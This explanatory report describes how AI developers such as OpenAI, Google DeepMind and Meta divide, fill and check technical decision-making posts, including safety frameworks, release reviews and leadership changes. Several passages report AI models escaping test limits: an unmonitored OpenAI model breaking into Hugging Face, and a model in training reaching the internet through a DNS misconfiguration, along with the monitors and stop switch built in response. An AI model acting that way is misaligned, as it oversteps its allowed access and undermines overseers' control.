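# How AI developers choose and check the people who make their technical decisions

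## Who makes the technical decisions at an AI developer?

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models and makes them available to the public, other firms or its own staff. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the best known. Their most advanced products are frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Many employees work on each one, but only a few are technical decision-makers, who have the final say over what the company trains, how it tests its models or whether it releases them.

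Outsiders learn about these people's powers mostly from the companies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives one detailed written account. It is a safety framework, which is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when it finds them. Such a document shows how a company has promised to make decisions. Evidence of whether it kept that promise comes from press reporting and the company's own announcements.

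### From data to release

Staff begin work on a model by collecting text, computer code and images. They remove what they judge useless or dangerous and decide how much of each kind of data to use. The model itself is a very long list of numbers, called weights. In the next stage, pre-training, a training program gives the model one passage after another, has it predict the next fragment of text, and adjusts the weights so that the next prediction is slightly better. After weeks or months, the model has learned a great deal but is still bad at following instructions.

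Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and software scores each attempt. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI says it used large-scale reinforcement learning to train its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. At this stage a model often runs code and uses tools, and it can reach a network unless somebody has blocked its access, so some of the risk arises well before customers use the model.

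Testing continues throughout a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a statement from November, divides that life into research in sealed-off computing environments, internal deployment (employees use the model for practical work) and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The evidence for a release can be extensive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's flagship model released in September, covers data and training, attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, invented facts, deception of users, and outside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research.

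Months can pass between the end of a model's training and its public release. OpenAI finished training GPT-3.5 in early 2022, and the model first became available to the public in ChatGPT that November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"*.

### Four kinds of decision

Engineers make most technical decisions during development without asking anyone, but four kinds of decision tend to be made by one person or a small group.

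A programme decision sets the data, training method or date for a whole model effort. A bad one can waste an entire training run, and the error shows late. Researchers try ideas on small models first, but somebody still has to judge whether a gain at small scale will hold at full scale, and the finished model may be the first solid evidence. Safety measures can be programme decisions too. In August 2026 OpenAI had its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. It also made a new monitoring system compulsory for its most capable training runs, which meant somebody had to approve the extra computing. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the system needs roughly 20% more computing, checks every fragment of text the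 model produces and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would add a formal decision point in the middle of training.

Whoever sets the test conditions decides what a model can access during training and testing, who or what monitors it, and how hard testers try to draw out its abilities. Loose conditions can do damage within days. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a test. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said nobody was monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access by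 exploiting a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address-lookup system. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Testing that doesn't push a model hard enough is harder to notice, because the low score looks like good news until a user with better tools gets more out of the model, perhaps months after release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* addresses this by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available, and treating any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

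Then somebody has to judge whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI tracks three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research) and sets two levels in each. "High" means that a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and "Critical" means that it opens a route with no precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as at least thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the company wrongly decides that a model has crossed a threshold, it loses time and sales, while the opposite mistake leads it to train or release a dangerous model with safeguards that are too weak. That second mistake may go unnoticed unless somebody exploits it.

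Test scores inform this judgement but do not settle it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), a companion document written in response to new laws in California and the European Union, calls the judgement "holistic". It explains that some tests can show that a model has not reached a threshold, but no set score proves that it has. For example, on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in its Astra model, in an announcement first reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company called its assessment preliminary and had not yet classified the model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the threshold. With the right tools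 and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without anyone guiding each step.

The fourth kind of decision is whether to release a model outside the company, and with what restrictions, if any. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but planned to keep its strongest cyber features for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Release decisions get the quickest feedback of the four kinds, since users find ordinary faults within hours, though misuse can take longer to surface. A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers unless it has already published the weights.

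### Posts and powers

Titles vary between companies, and so do the powers that come with the same title. The table below shows roughly how these powers are usually divided. Its last two rows describe OpenAI.

| Post | Can start | Can stop | Only advises on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Any programme or release | Any programme or release | Nothing, though the board can overrule |
| Chief AI officer | All AI work, within limits the chief executive sets | The same work | Whatever the chief executive reserves |
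| Chief scientist or head of research | Research projects and training runs | The same projects and runs | Release, unless the chief executive delegates it |
| Head of safety | Tests and work on safeguards | Work that breaks a safety rule, if the company grants that power | Release, and how much risk to accept |
| Safety Advisory Group | Deeper tests | Nothing on its own authority | Safeguards and release |
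| Board's Safety and Security Committee | Reviews of decisions | A release, by delaying it | (Oversees more than it advises) |

A chief scientist sets the research direction. A head of research, where that is a separate post, runs the teams that carry it out. A chief AI officer runs a company's whole AI organisation and need not be a researcher. At OpenAI, none of these titles comes with a vote on release. The *Preparedness Framework* gives the chief scientist no separate role, although the chief executive may delegate the final decision to anyone, including the chief scientist.

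OpenAI divides the work of a "head of safety" among several people, including a head of safety systems, a head of preparedness and a chief information security officer. The head of preparedness leads the technical strategy and execution of the company's preparedness framework, according to the job listing described in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The Financial Times has since reported that OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

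The power to stop work at OpenAI changed in practice after the Hugging Face incident. Teams whose training runs fall short of the new requirements can't proceed until the problems are fixed, according to Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. This means nobody has to win an argument about a particular run to stop it. OpenAI has also built a central switch that can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, IT之家 reported, so a halt no longer depends on each research team having made its own off switch.

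Outside evaluators have access to a developer's models but cannot veto its decisions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators will examine models and safeguards inside the company and publish reports.

### How a release decision travels through OpenAI

The steps below are from version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, but in November it still described its advisory group as reviewer and its board committee as overseer. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from the same month, also contains a Preparedness assessment.

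The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and any significant agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps), even one that only employees will use. Staff first run automated tests. For each test, the company has already set a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. The results, with notes on anything odd about them, go into a Capabilities Report.

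The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders from different departments. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or an outside assessment. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each with a protection, gives evidence that the protection works, and estimates the remaining risk. It also has to state its notable limitations.

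The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. OpenAI instructs it to keep any further demands as "targeted and non-disruptive" as possible. The group must judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI does not define how sure it must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, argues that the document is therefore not much of a commitment.

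The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to accept the remaining risk and go ahead. Leadership can also decide without the advisory group, which has no power to "filibuster", in the document's word. Leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms that leadership may renew. It could therefore decline to renew the term of an adviser who keeps saying no, though nothing public shows that this has happened.

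At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) states that company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases and that the committee has the authority to delay a release.

Astra was a difficult test of this process. For Critical cyber capability, version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI announced a narrower pause, covering only the Astra activities that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. This is defensible, since the model had no Critical designation until 1 September and the new controls might themselves count as the missing standard. But the people who rule on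 that question, subject to the board, also decide on the release.

### Pressure, and what "competence" means

Every step in this procedure takes time, which matters when rivals are close. Competitive pressure is the loss of users, money or staff to a rival that a developer expects if a decision takes longer. Because it depends on what the developer expects, it can influence a decision even when the rival turns out to have nothing ready.

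OpenAI's rules allow it to lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level there without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, say publicly what it is doing, and stay more protective than the other developer. In a November 2026 lawsuit, California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, ITPro reported. OpenAI says that it now accepts slower releases in order to get stronger evidence. No court has tested either claim.

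Competence can mean at least three things here, and the people under this pressure can be competent in one sense but not the others.

Technical knowledge is the ability to interpret evidence. A low score on a hacking test may mean that a model cannot hack, or that the testers gave it poor tools. A leader who has never run such a test may not think to ask which explanation is right.

Judgement under uncertainty is the ability to act sensibly when the evidence is inconclusive, as when a company "cannot rule out" that its model is dangerous and must choose between waiting and proceeding. In July 2026, OpenAI had ample technical knowledge but still left a model unmonitored because it had underestimated what the model could do. One incident is weak evidence of poor judgement, since a reasonable decision can also turn out badly, but it shows that expertise does not always prevent a harmful underestimate.

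OpenAI's procedure depends heavily on people's willingness to report bad news, which is a matter of character and incentives more than of skill. The advisory group works from reports that other staff compile, the chief executive hears the group's recommendation, and the board committee hears from company leaders. Someone can soften the message at each step. As a safeguard, any employee may report a suspected breach of the framework, or ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. An outsider can look up a candidate's published research in an afternoon, but finding out what that person did the last time a bad test result threatened a launch date is much harder, because the people who know usually still work at the company where it happened.

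## How do these leaders get their jobs?

People reach these posts in four main ways: they found the company, rise through its research staff, move from a rival, or arrive when a larger company buys or invests in the one they run. The route affects how much the employer knows about how a candidate behaves when a bad result threatens a launch.

### What each route offers

Founders get their jobs by starting the company. They know why it made its early technical choices, and they often have enough authority to protect a slow research project from investors who want revenue. But nobody compared them with other candidates, and the board may be unable to remove them. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, its chief executive and co-founder, in 2023, and he returned within days.

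Employers know the most about candidates they promote from their own research staff. Managers have watched these researchers for years, on failed projects as well as successful ones, and know who admits it when results disappoint. Promoted researchers also understand the company's models in detail. But they probably helped choose the current approach and may be slow to notice if it is failing. Current leaders also decide whom to promote, and they may prefer someone who agrees with them.

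A leader hired from a rival knows how another developer trains and tests its models, and has no loyalty to any faction in the new company. But the employer has to rely more on interviews and reputation, because the people who saw the candidate's work are now competitors with little reason to give a frank reference. A person who has left one developer for a better offer may also do so again.

When a company buys another, it can study what the candidate's team has already built, and it gets people who are used to working together. But it may have to offer a senior post to close the deal. Google paid billions to hire Noam Shazeer and a team of his researchers away from his startup, and he became a co-leader of Gemini, its main family of models. NDTV reported that he left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years later. Alexandr Wang also got his post through a deal, taking charge of Meta's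 AI work after Meta invested in his data company, Scale AI, but he didn't have Shazeer's research background.

### Google combines its laboratories

A leader can take more than one of these routes. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and kept running it after Google bought it in 2014. Jeff Dean, already a highly respected engineer at Google, co-founded a separate American research unit there, Google Brain, in 2011. The two groups worked separately until OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which surprised Google. In 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged them into Google DeepMind and made Hassabis its chief executive and Dean its chief scientist.

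Hassabis handed management of Gemini to his deputies soon after starting it in 2023, according to two people cited in *Google's DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*, a Reuters report published by The Indian Express. Dean, Shazeer and another researcher, Oriol Vinyals, led the technical work. In 2025 Pichai gave DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, an additional post as Google's chief AI architect. Kavukcuoglu moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and reported to Pichai. Five of Reuters' sources said he took over supervising model development more than a year before August 2026. Hassabis kept the title of chief executive during that time.

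*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 and that it outperformed every rival. Anthropic and OpenAI soon overtook it. In May 2026, Google presented its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, and promised it for June, but missed that date and another in mid-July. Two people told Reuters that internal tests showed the model still trailed its rivals in areas such as coding.

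A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that the problem began in the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while its rivals worked on coding and agents. Two of Reuters' sources also blamed a shortage of computing power and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders, which left fewer resources for coding. If these accounts are right, Google made a poor programme decision and took most of a year to see the consequences. The company acknowledged that it had to improve at coding but declined to comment on the causes Reuters' sources gave. It later shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to United Daily News' *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (2026).

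### The change of August 2026

On 5 August, when the model was about two months late, Pichai announced that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Kavukcuoglu would run the laboratory as a senior vice president. Dean and Vinyals left to start a research company, Discovery Loop, with two other Google engineers, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le. Shazeer had left in June, so Gemini lost all three of its technical co-leaders, Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals, in about two months.

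A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu now has the final say on major decisions at DeepMind. Hassabis advises on models and research and has few direct reports. Dean, by contrast, had helped lead Gemini as chief scientist.

Google published Pichai's and Hassabis's memos to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long discussed a role that would let Hassabis concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what the human mind can do. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt close and that he wanted time for "the big picture". Neither man mentioned the delayed model, though Pichai referred to areas where Google needed to improve.

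Alphabet gave no details of what prompted the moves or why they happened at the same time, according to another Reuters report, The Indian Express' *Google AI chief Demis Hassabis becomes Alphabet chief scientist in leadership shakeup*. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that a spokesperson said Hassabis's move and Dean's departure were unconnected. Dean explained his departure by telling the New York Times that, outside a public company, his team could make choices that were not purely in a company's financial interest, according to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

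Many outsiders took the change as a judgment on Google's position in the AI race. The timing fits that explanation, but the choice of successor fits it less well. Kavukcuoglu had been supervising model development while Gemini fell behind, and Hassabis wrote in his memo that the models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while". So if Pichai was responding to the delay, he promoted the executive closest to it. He may have blamed the chip shortage or the quarrels among project leaders, which one person with clear authority might be able to settle. The public evidence fits that explanation, but it equally fits a simpler one, that he gave the title to the man who was already doing the job.

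Some of the support for Kavukcuoglu was commercial. Senior leaders at Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to businesses, welcomed his appointment because they expected it to help them sell more, according to one person with direct knowledge. Another told Reuters that the leaders hoped it would ease tensions with DeepMind over Google's limited supply of AI chips. Kavukcuoglu was already DeepMind's main contact with the cloud division before he moved to California. Both accounts are anonymous and describe the views of executives who stood to gain, so they are better evidence of what Google Cloud wanted than of how well Kavukcuoglu judges a model.

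Kavukcuoglu has a strong research record. He completed a doctorate in computer science at New York University under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, according to Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division*. Pichai credited him with starting DeepMind's deep learning team and leading breakthroughs such as WaveNet, which generates speech, and DQN, which learned to play video games. Both were about a decade old by then. Pichai didn't cite any decisions about Gemini, although Gemini was most of the job. A person familiar with the matter gave Axios more recent reasons, saying that Kavukcuoglu had been more formally involved in recent releases than Hassabis and had handled the company's internal politics well.

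The change also replaced a founder with an executive who had risen through the ranks. Some people who had worked with Hassabis told Reuters that he often put science ahead of making money for Google and opposed projects that might have brought in revenue or strengthened its position in AI. His allies rejected this. Under him, DeepMind pursued a wider range of research than its rivals did, which may have helped science but hurt Gemini. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was now shifting from London to Mountain View. Google disputed that and said the laboratory would keep its research autonomy. Kavukcuoglu may well defend long-term projects too, but he doesn't have a founder's standing.

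### OpenAI promotes its researchers and hires a safety leader

OpenAI has filled its top research posts from within. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its first chief scientist, left in May 2024, six months after he and other board members voted to fire Altman. OpenAI replaced him with Jakub Pachocki, its director of research, who had joined in 2017 and led the development of GPT-4. In March 2025 it made Mark Chen, who had been a researcher there since 2018, chief research officer, in charge of the research teams.

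So Altman and his colleagues had seen both men work for years before promoting them. Knowing a candidate this well reduces the risk of a bad appointment but can't remove it. Pachocki was chief scientist when OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face, though he may not have set the conditions of that test himself.

OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, with a base salary of $555,000, and in February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from its rival Anthropic (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*).

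OpenAI's advertisement, *Head of Preparedness*, is a rare public description of what a developer wants in such a leader. OpenAI wanted deep technical expertise in machine learning, AI safety, testing, security or a related field. It also wanted someone who had designed or run rigorous tests of complex systems and was comfortable making high-stakes technical judgements under uncertainty. The ideal candidate had also led technical teams or projects across departments, and could bring people together around safety decisions and deliver good work to tight deadlines. Experience in cybersecurity, biosecurity or deceptive models was only "nice to have".

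OpenAI did not ask for a degree or a minimum number of years' experience. For a lower post, a technical lead in safety research, it asked for a doctorate or other degree in a relevant field and at least four years in AI safety. More flexibility can be reasonable at the top, where there are few candidates and the best may have unusual careers. But vaguer criteria also make the appointment depend more on the private judgement of whoever makes it.

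OpenAI's list of criteria covers technical knowledge and judgement under uncertainty fairly well, but it covers willingness to deliver bad news much less. OpenAI wanted a clear communicator who could build agreement, but it did not ask whether candidates had ever delayed a launch or stood by an unwelcome test result.

Mint's *Things to move fast* summarised Scandinaro's LinkedIn profile, which showed about nine months on Anthropic's technical staff. Before that, he spent nearly three years as a product manager at Google DeepMind, where he worked on synthetic data (training material that software generates) for Gemini. He had also worked for the data company Palantir, the game-software company Unity and the robotics company Everyday Robots. Tang added that Scandinaro had previously been listed as a member of an AI safety team at Anthropic. His career includes relevant experience, but an outsider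 can't tell from it how much of the testing he designed himself.

Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere, for this role", but did not explain how he compared the candidates. About five months later, Scandinaro moved to a narrower job studying the implications of AI systems that improve themselves, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). By August, the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety. Five months is too short to show whether Altman chose well.

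OpenAI published what it was looking for. When Pichai and Hassabis announced Kavukcuoglu's promotion, they listed his achievements but gave no selection criteria and mentioned no other candidates. Both companies praised the person they had chosen, but neither published an assessment that an outsider could check. These are only two appointments, so other leading developers may publish more, and practice may differ for other posts.

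### Founders, and the testimony about Elon Musk

There can be even less on paper about how founders get their roles, because there may be no vacancy to describe. Sergey Brin, who co-founded Google, no longer has an executive title or a post from which anyone could remove him, but he can still influence programme decisions. In April 2026 he urged hundreds of DeepMind staff to move faster, and one person told Reuters that Brin had pushed computing and other resources towards chosen areas, including AI that improves itself. Another source said that Kavukcuoglu had Brin's backing. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about Brin's involvement. One DeepMind engineer admired how hands-on Brin was and told Nolan they had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office, where he is based, and visited Mountain View regularly.

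In spring 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, one co-founder gave a sworn opinion of another's technical competence, which is unusual. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and given it $38 million, accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit.

Brockman testified that during a power struggle at OpenAI around 2017, a major concern was that Musk lacked expertise in AI and would not spend the time needed to become good at it. "He did not – and I believe does not – know AI," Brockman told the court, as reported in Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial*.

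Brockman had worked with Musk and was in a position to know, but he also had a financial reason to belittle him. Brockman, a defendant, acknowledged in court that he held a $30 billion stake in OpenAI without having invested anything himself, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake* (2026). Musk was asking the court to make OpenAI a pure non-profit again, which would have threatened that stake. Musk had a financial reason to belittle Brockman too, because by then he owned a competitor, xAI.

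Musk had testified the week before, and in the reported parts he did not directly address his technical knowledge. He described his contribution to OpenAI as capital, connections and a vision of AI for the public good. OpenAI's lawyer suggested that Musk left the board in February 2018 because the others would not give him sole control. Musk said he left to focus on his other companies, including SpaceX and Tesla (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026, *Elon Musk's courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week*). His explanation is compatible with Brockman's complaint that Musk would not put in the time.

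*Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the jury rejected Musk's suit in May. The case was about OpenAI's change from a charity to a business, so the verdict did not settle whether Musk understands AI.

The models built by Musk's company, xAI, offer some indirect evidence. Micah Hill-Smith, chief executive of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that in August 2026 Google's strongest released model ranked below xAI's on the firm's intelligence index. So if Brockman is right about Musk, a developer can build a strong model without an AI expert at the top. But Musk's engineers built the model, and a ranking can't show whether he would recognise a badly designed safety test.

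## What happened when Meta put a non-researcher in charge?

In June 2025 Meta put Alexandr Wang in charge of all its AI work. He was 28, had built a company that supplied training data, and had never led the training of a frontier model. Google and OpenAI have given their most senior research posts to people with long research records, so Meta's choice is a rare chance to see how a developer performs under someone who lacks such a record. Most accounts of events inside Meta come from unnamed people who spoke to newspapers, or from Wang and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. The evidence about the models is better, because outside organisations tested them.

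### Llama 4

Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone could download and adapt, were a success in 2023 and 2024. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was poorly received. Critics thought Meta had rushed the release, disclosed too little and perhaps inflated the model's test results, according to Goldman (2025), in *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble to keep pace*. Meta also seemed to be falling behind DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights too.

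The argument about test results concerned benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. A developer can inflate a benchmark score by training the model on the test questions, so that it remembers the answers instead of working them out. It can also build several versions of a model and report the best score on each test, so that every score is real but no single version achieved them all. In April 2025 Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, publicly denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on test sets. But the version Meta had submitted to Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, was tuned for conversation and was not the one it released to the public.

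Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, told the Financial Times in January 2026, after he had left the company, that the team had used different versions for different benchmarks to get better results. That doesn't contradict Al-Dahle, whose denial was about training on test questions. LeCun worked in a separate research lab, FAIR, so he was describing other people's work, though he was senior enough to have heard about it.

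LeCun said that because of the affair, Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" (eWEEK, *AI Godfather Slams Meta's $300M Bet on 29-Year-Old Boss*, 2026). He also said that Zuckerberg sidelined the entire generative AI organisation (Small, *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'*, 2026).

Zuckerberg gave a milder explanation in an interview for Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab* in September 2025. He said he hadn't felt that Meta was on course to reach the frontier, so he decided to step back and build a new laboratory. The two explanations are broadly compatible, because a chief executive who can't trust his team's test scores will struggle to judge the team's progress.

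### How Zuckerberg chose Wang

Zuckerberg and Wang already knew each other. According to Entrepreneur's *Meta's 29-Year-Old AI Chief*, a Meta executive introduced them in 2021 or 2022, their first meeting took about a year to arrange, and they then spoke roughly every six months. Wang's company, Scale AI, also sold data to Meta.

*A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) summarises an October 2026 podcast interview in which Zuckerberg and Wang described what happened next. Shortly after Llama 4 came out, Zuckerberg messaged Wang to ask for a call. They talked for about 44 minutes, by Zuckerberg's recollection, and two days later Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Wang's first principle was that Meta needed a small team of exceptional people. He also thought Meta should be willing to start over. Zuckerberg wanted somebody who could persuade the best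 researchers to leave their laboratories, and he decided that Wang could.

These ideas are about staffing, and Zuckerberg seems to have made the hire in large part to help with recruitment. But the podcast came out in the same week as a major Meta model, when both men had good reason to make the appointment sound wise. It is weaker evidence of Zuckerberg's reasons in 2025 than a document from the time would be.

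In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Wang left his post there to report directly to Zuckerberg. In a statement quoted by Sengupta in *Meta Chief AI Officer Alexandr Wang reveals Mark Zuckerberg's interesting WhatsApp habit*, Meta said that it would do more work with Scale on data for AI models and that Wang would join its superintelligence efforts. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability at almost everything.

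In a memo to staff on 30 June, obtained by Fortune (2025), Zuckerberg said that a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, would include all of the company's AI research and product teams. Wang would lead it as chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software platform GitHub and a longtime investor in Scale, would lead the work on AI products and applied research. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Zuckerberg also named 11 researchers who had come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and called Wang "the most impressive founder of his generation".

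Wang did have relevant experience. He took five advanced computer science courses in his first year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then dropped out and co-founded Scale in 2016. Scale hired many contractors to label data, which developers including Meta and OpenAI used to train models. Wang therefore knew one important part of model development well and had spent years learning what the leading laboratories wanted to buy, but he had not run the stages that come after the data arrives. *Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg e virou peça-chave* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, pointed out that a researcher known for building frontier models would have been the more obvious choice.

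Even his record on data had a problem that Meta knew about. In 2023, Meta researchers found that ChatGPT had written some of the data Scale supplied, and the contract nearly collapsed, according to a profile in the Israeli newspaper Globes, *המיליארדר ההיפסטר שמאחורי סוכן ה–AI המצליח של מטא*, which relays earlier Wall Street Journal reporting. Scale blamed contractors in Kenya who had found a way around its systems.

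Meta's official biography, *Alexandr Wang*, leaves that out and credits him with building Scale to a valuation of nearly $29 billion. Scale was worth nearly $14 billion a year earlier, and the higher figure is about the value implied by Meta's own purchase of 49% for $14.3 billion. It therefore measures how much Meta wanted the deal, and using it as evidence that Wang deserved the job would be circular.

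### A chief scientist underneath him

In July 2025 Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of the new organisation, reporting to Wang. Zhao had arrived from OpenAI the month before. He co-wrote the original ChatGPT research paper and was a key researcher on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, according to Wagner (2025), in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*.

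Zuckerberg wrote that Zhao had co-founded the laboratory and been its lead scientist "from day one", and that the announcement only made this formal. But Meta had been looking for a chief scientist for months. Whatever his full reasons, the appointment put someone who had helped to build frontier models directly below a chief AI officer who hadn't.

The arrangement also left Meta with two chief scientists. LeCun kept the title at FAIR but now reported to Wang, who was less than half his age and had published none of the field's important research.

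### LeCun's objection and his prediction

LeCun left in November 2025. According to NDTV, he quit rather than report to Wang. Two months later he told the Financial Times that Wang had "no experience with research or how you practice research, how you do it". He also said that many people had already left and many others would follow.

The first part of this worry is reasonable. Research managers have to judge work that mostly fails, and they need to know whether a failure came from a bad idea or a bad experiment. People usually learn this by running their own experiments. Good researchers may also dislike working for someone who can't do research.

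LeCun also had a complaint separate from the one about Wang. He thinks large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Llama, are "a dead end when it comes to superintelligence", and he described Meta's new recruits as "completely LLM-pilled". He started a company to pursue a different approach. But if he is right, an experienced researcher leading the same programme would reach the same dead end, so this complaint isn't evidence of whether Wang was the wrong person to lead it. LeCun was also a competitor by then, and had lost out in the reorganisation he was criticising.

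### Products first, or the frontier first?

Wang soon disagreed with two of Zuckerberg's longest-serving executives, Chris Cox, who ran Meta's products, and Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer. According to a New York Times report relayed by NDTV, Wang wanted to concentrate on catching up with Google's and OpenAI's models, while Cox and Bosworth wanted to use data from Facebook and Instagram to build products that people would use.

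This was a programme decision. Cox and Bosworth could point to Meta's billions of users and their posts, photographs and videos, an advantage no rival could copy. A model trained on that material might be very good at the things people do on Meta's apps, but it would probably learn less about difficult programming or mathematics, and computing time used for one aim would not be available for the other. Wang's position also made sense, because a generally capable model can support many products, including some that nobody has planned yet. But it was riskier, because if Meta never caught up, it would have spent a fortune on a model that was second-rate at everything.

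Wang, the non-researcher, was arguing for the position closer to pure research, though neither position is obviously the one a researcher would take. The division may also have been less sharp than the reports suggest. In Cheeky Pint's podcast *Muse Wonder* (October 2026), Zuckerberg said that Wang had focused from the beginning on models that handle images and video as well as text, because these matter so much to how people use Meta's services. He added that Meta's own stock of images and video was "very helpful". Zuckerberg was speaking in retrospect and had a product to promote, but the programme he described combined elements of both positions.

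In March 2026, nine months after Wang arrived, Meta set up a new applied AI engineering organisation under Maher Saba, a vice president from the division that makes its headsets and smart glasses. One of its two teams would build internal tools and the other would supply data for the models. NDTV reported that Wang's engineering teams and data pipelines were moving to other executives, along with oversight of two unreleased models, code-named Avocado and Mango. NDTV took this as a sign that Zuckerberg was reducing Wang's influence.

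Meta described the change differently. Saba told staff in a memo that his unit would work closely with Meta Superintelligence Labs to develop "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster". People familiar with the matter later said the company meant the change to improve collaboration between teams, not to shrink Wang's role, according to a June review in the Financial Express.

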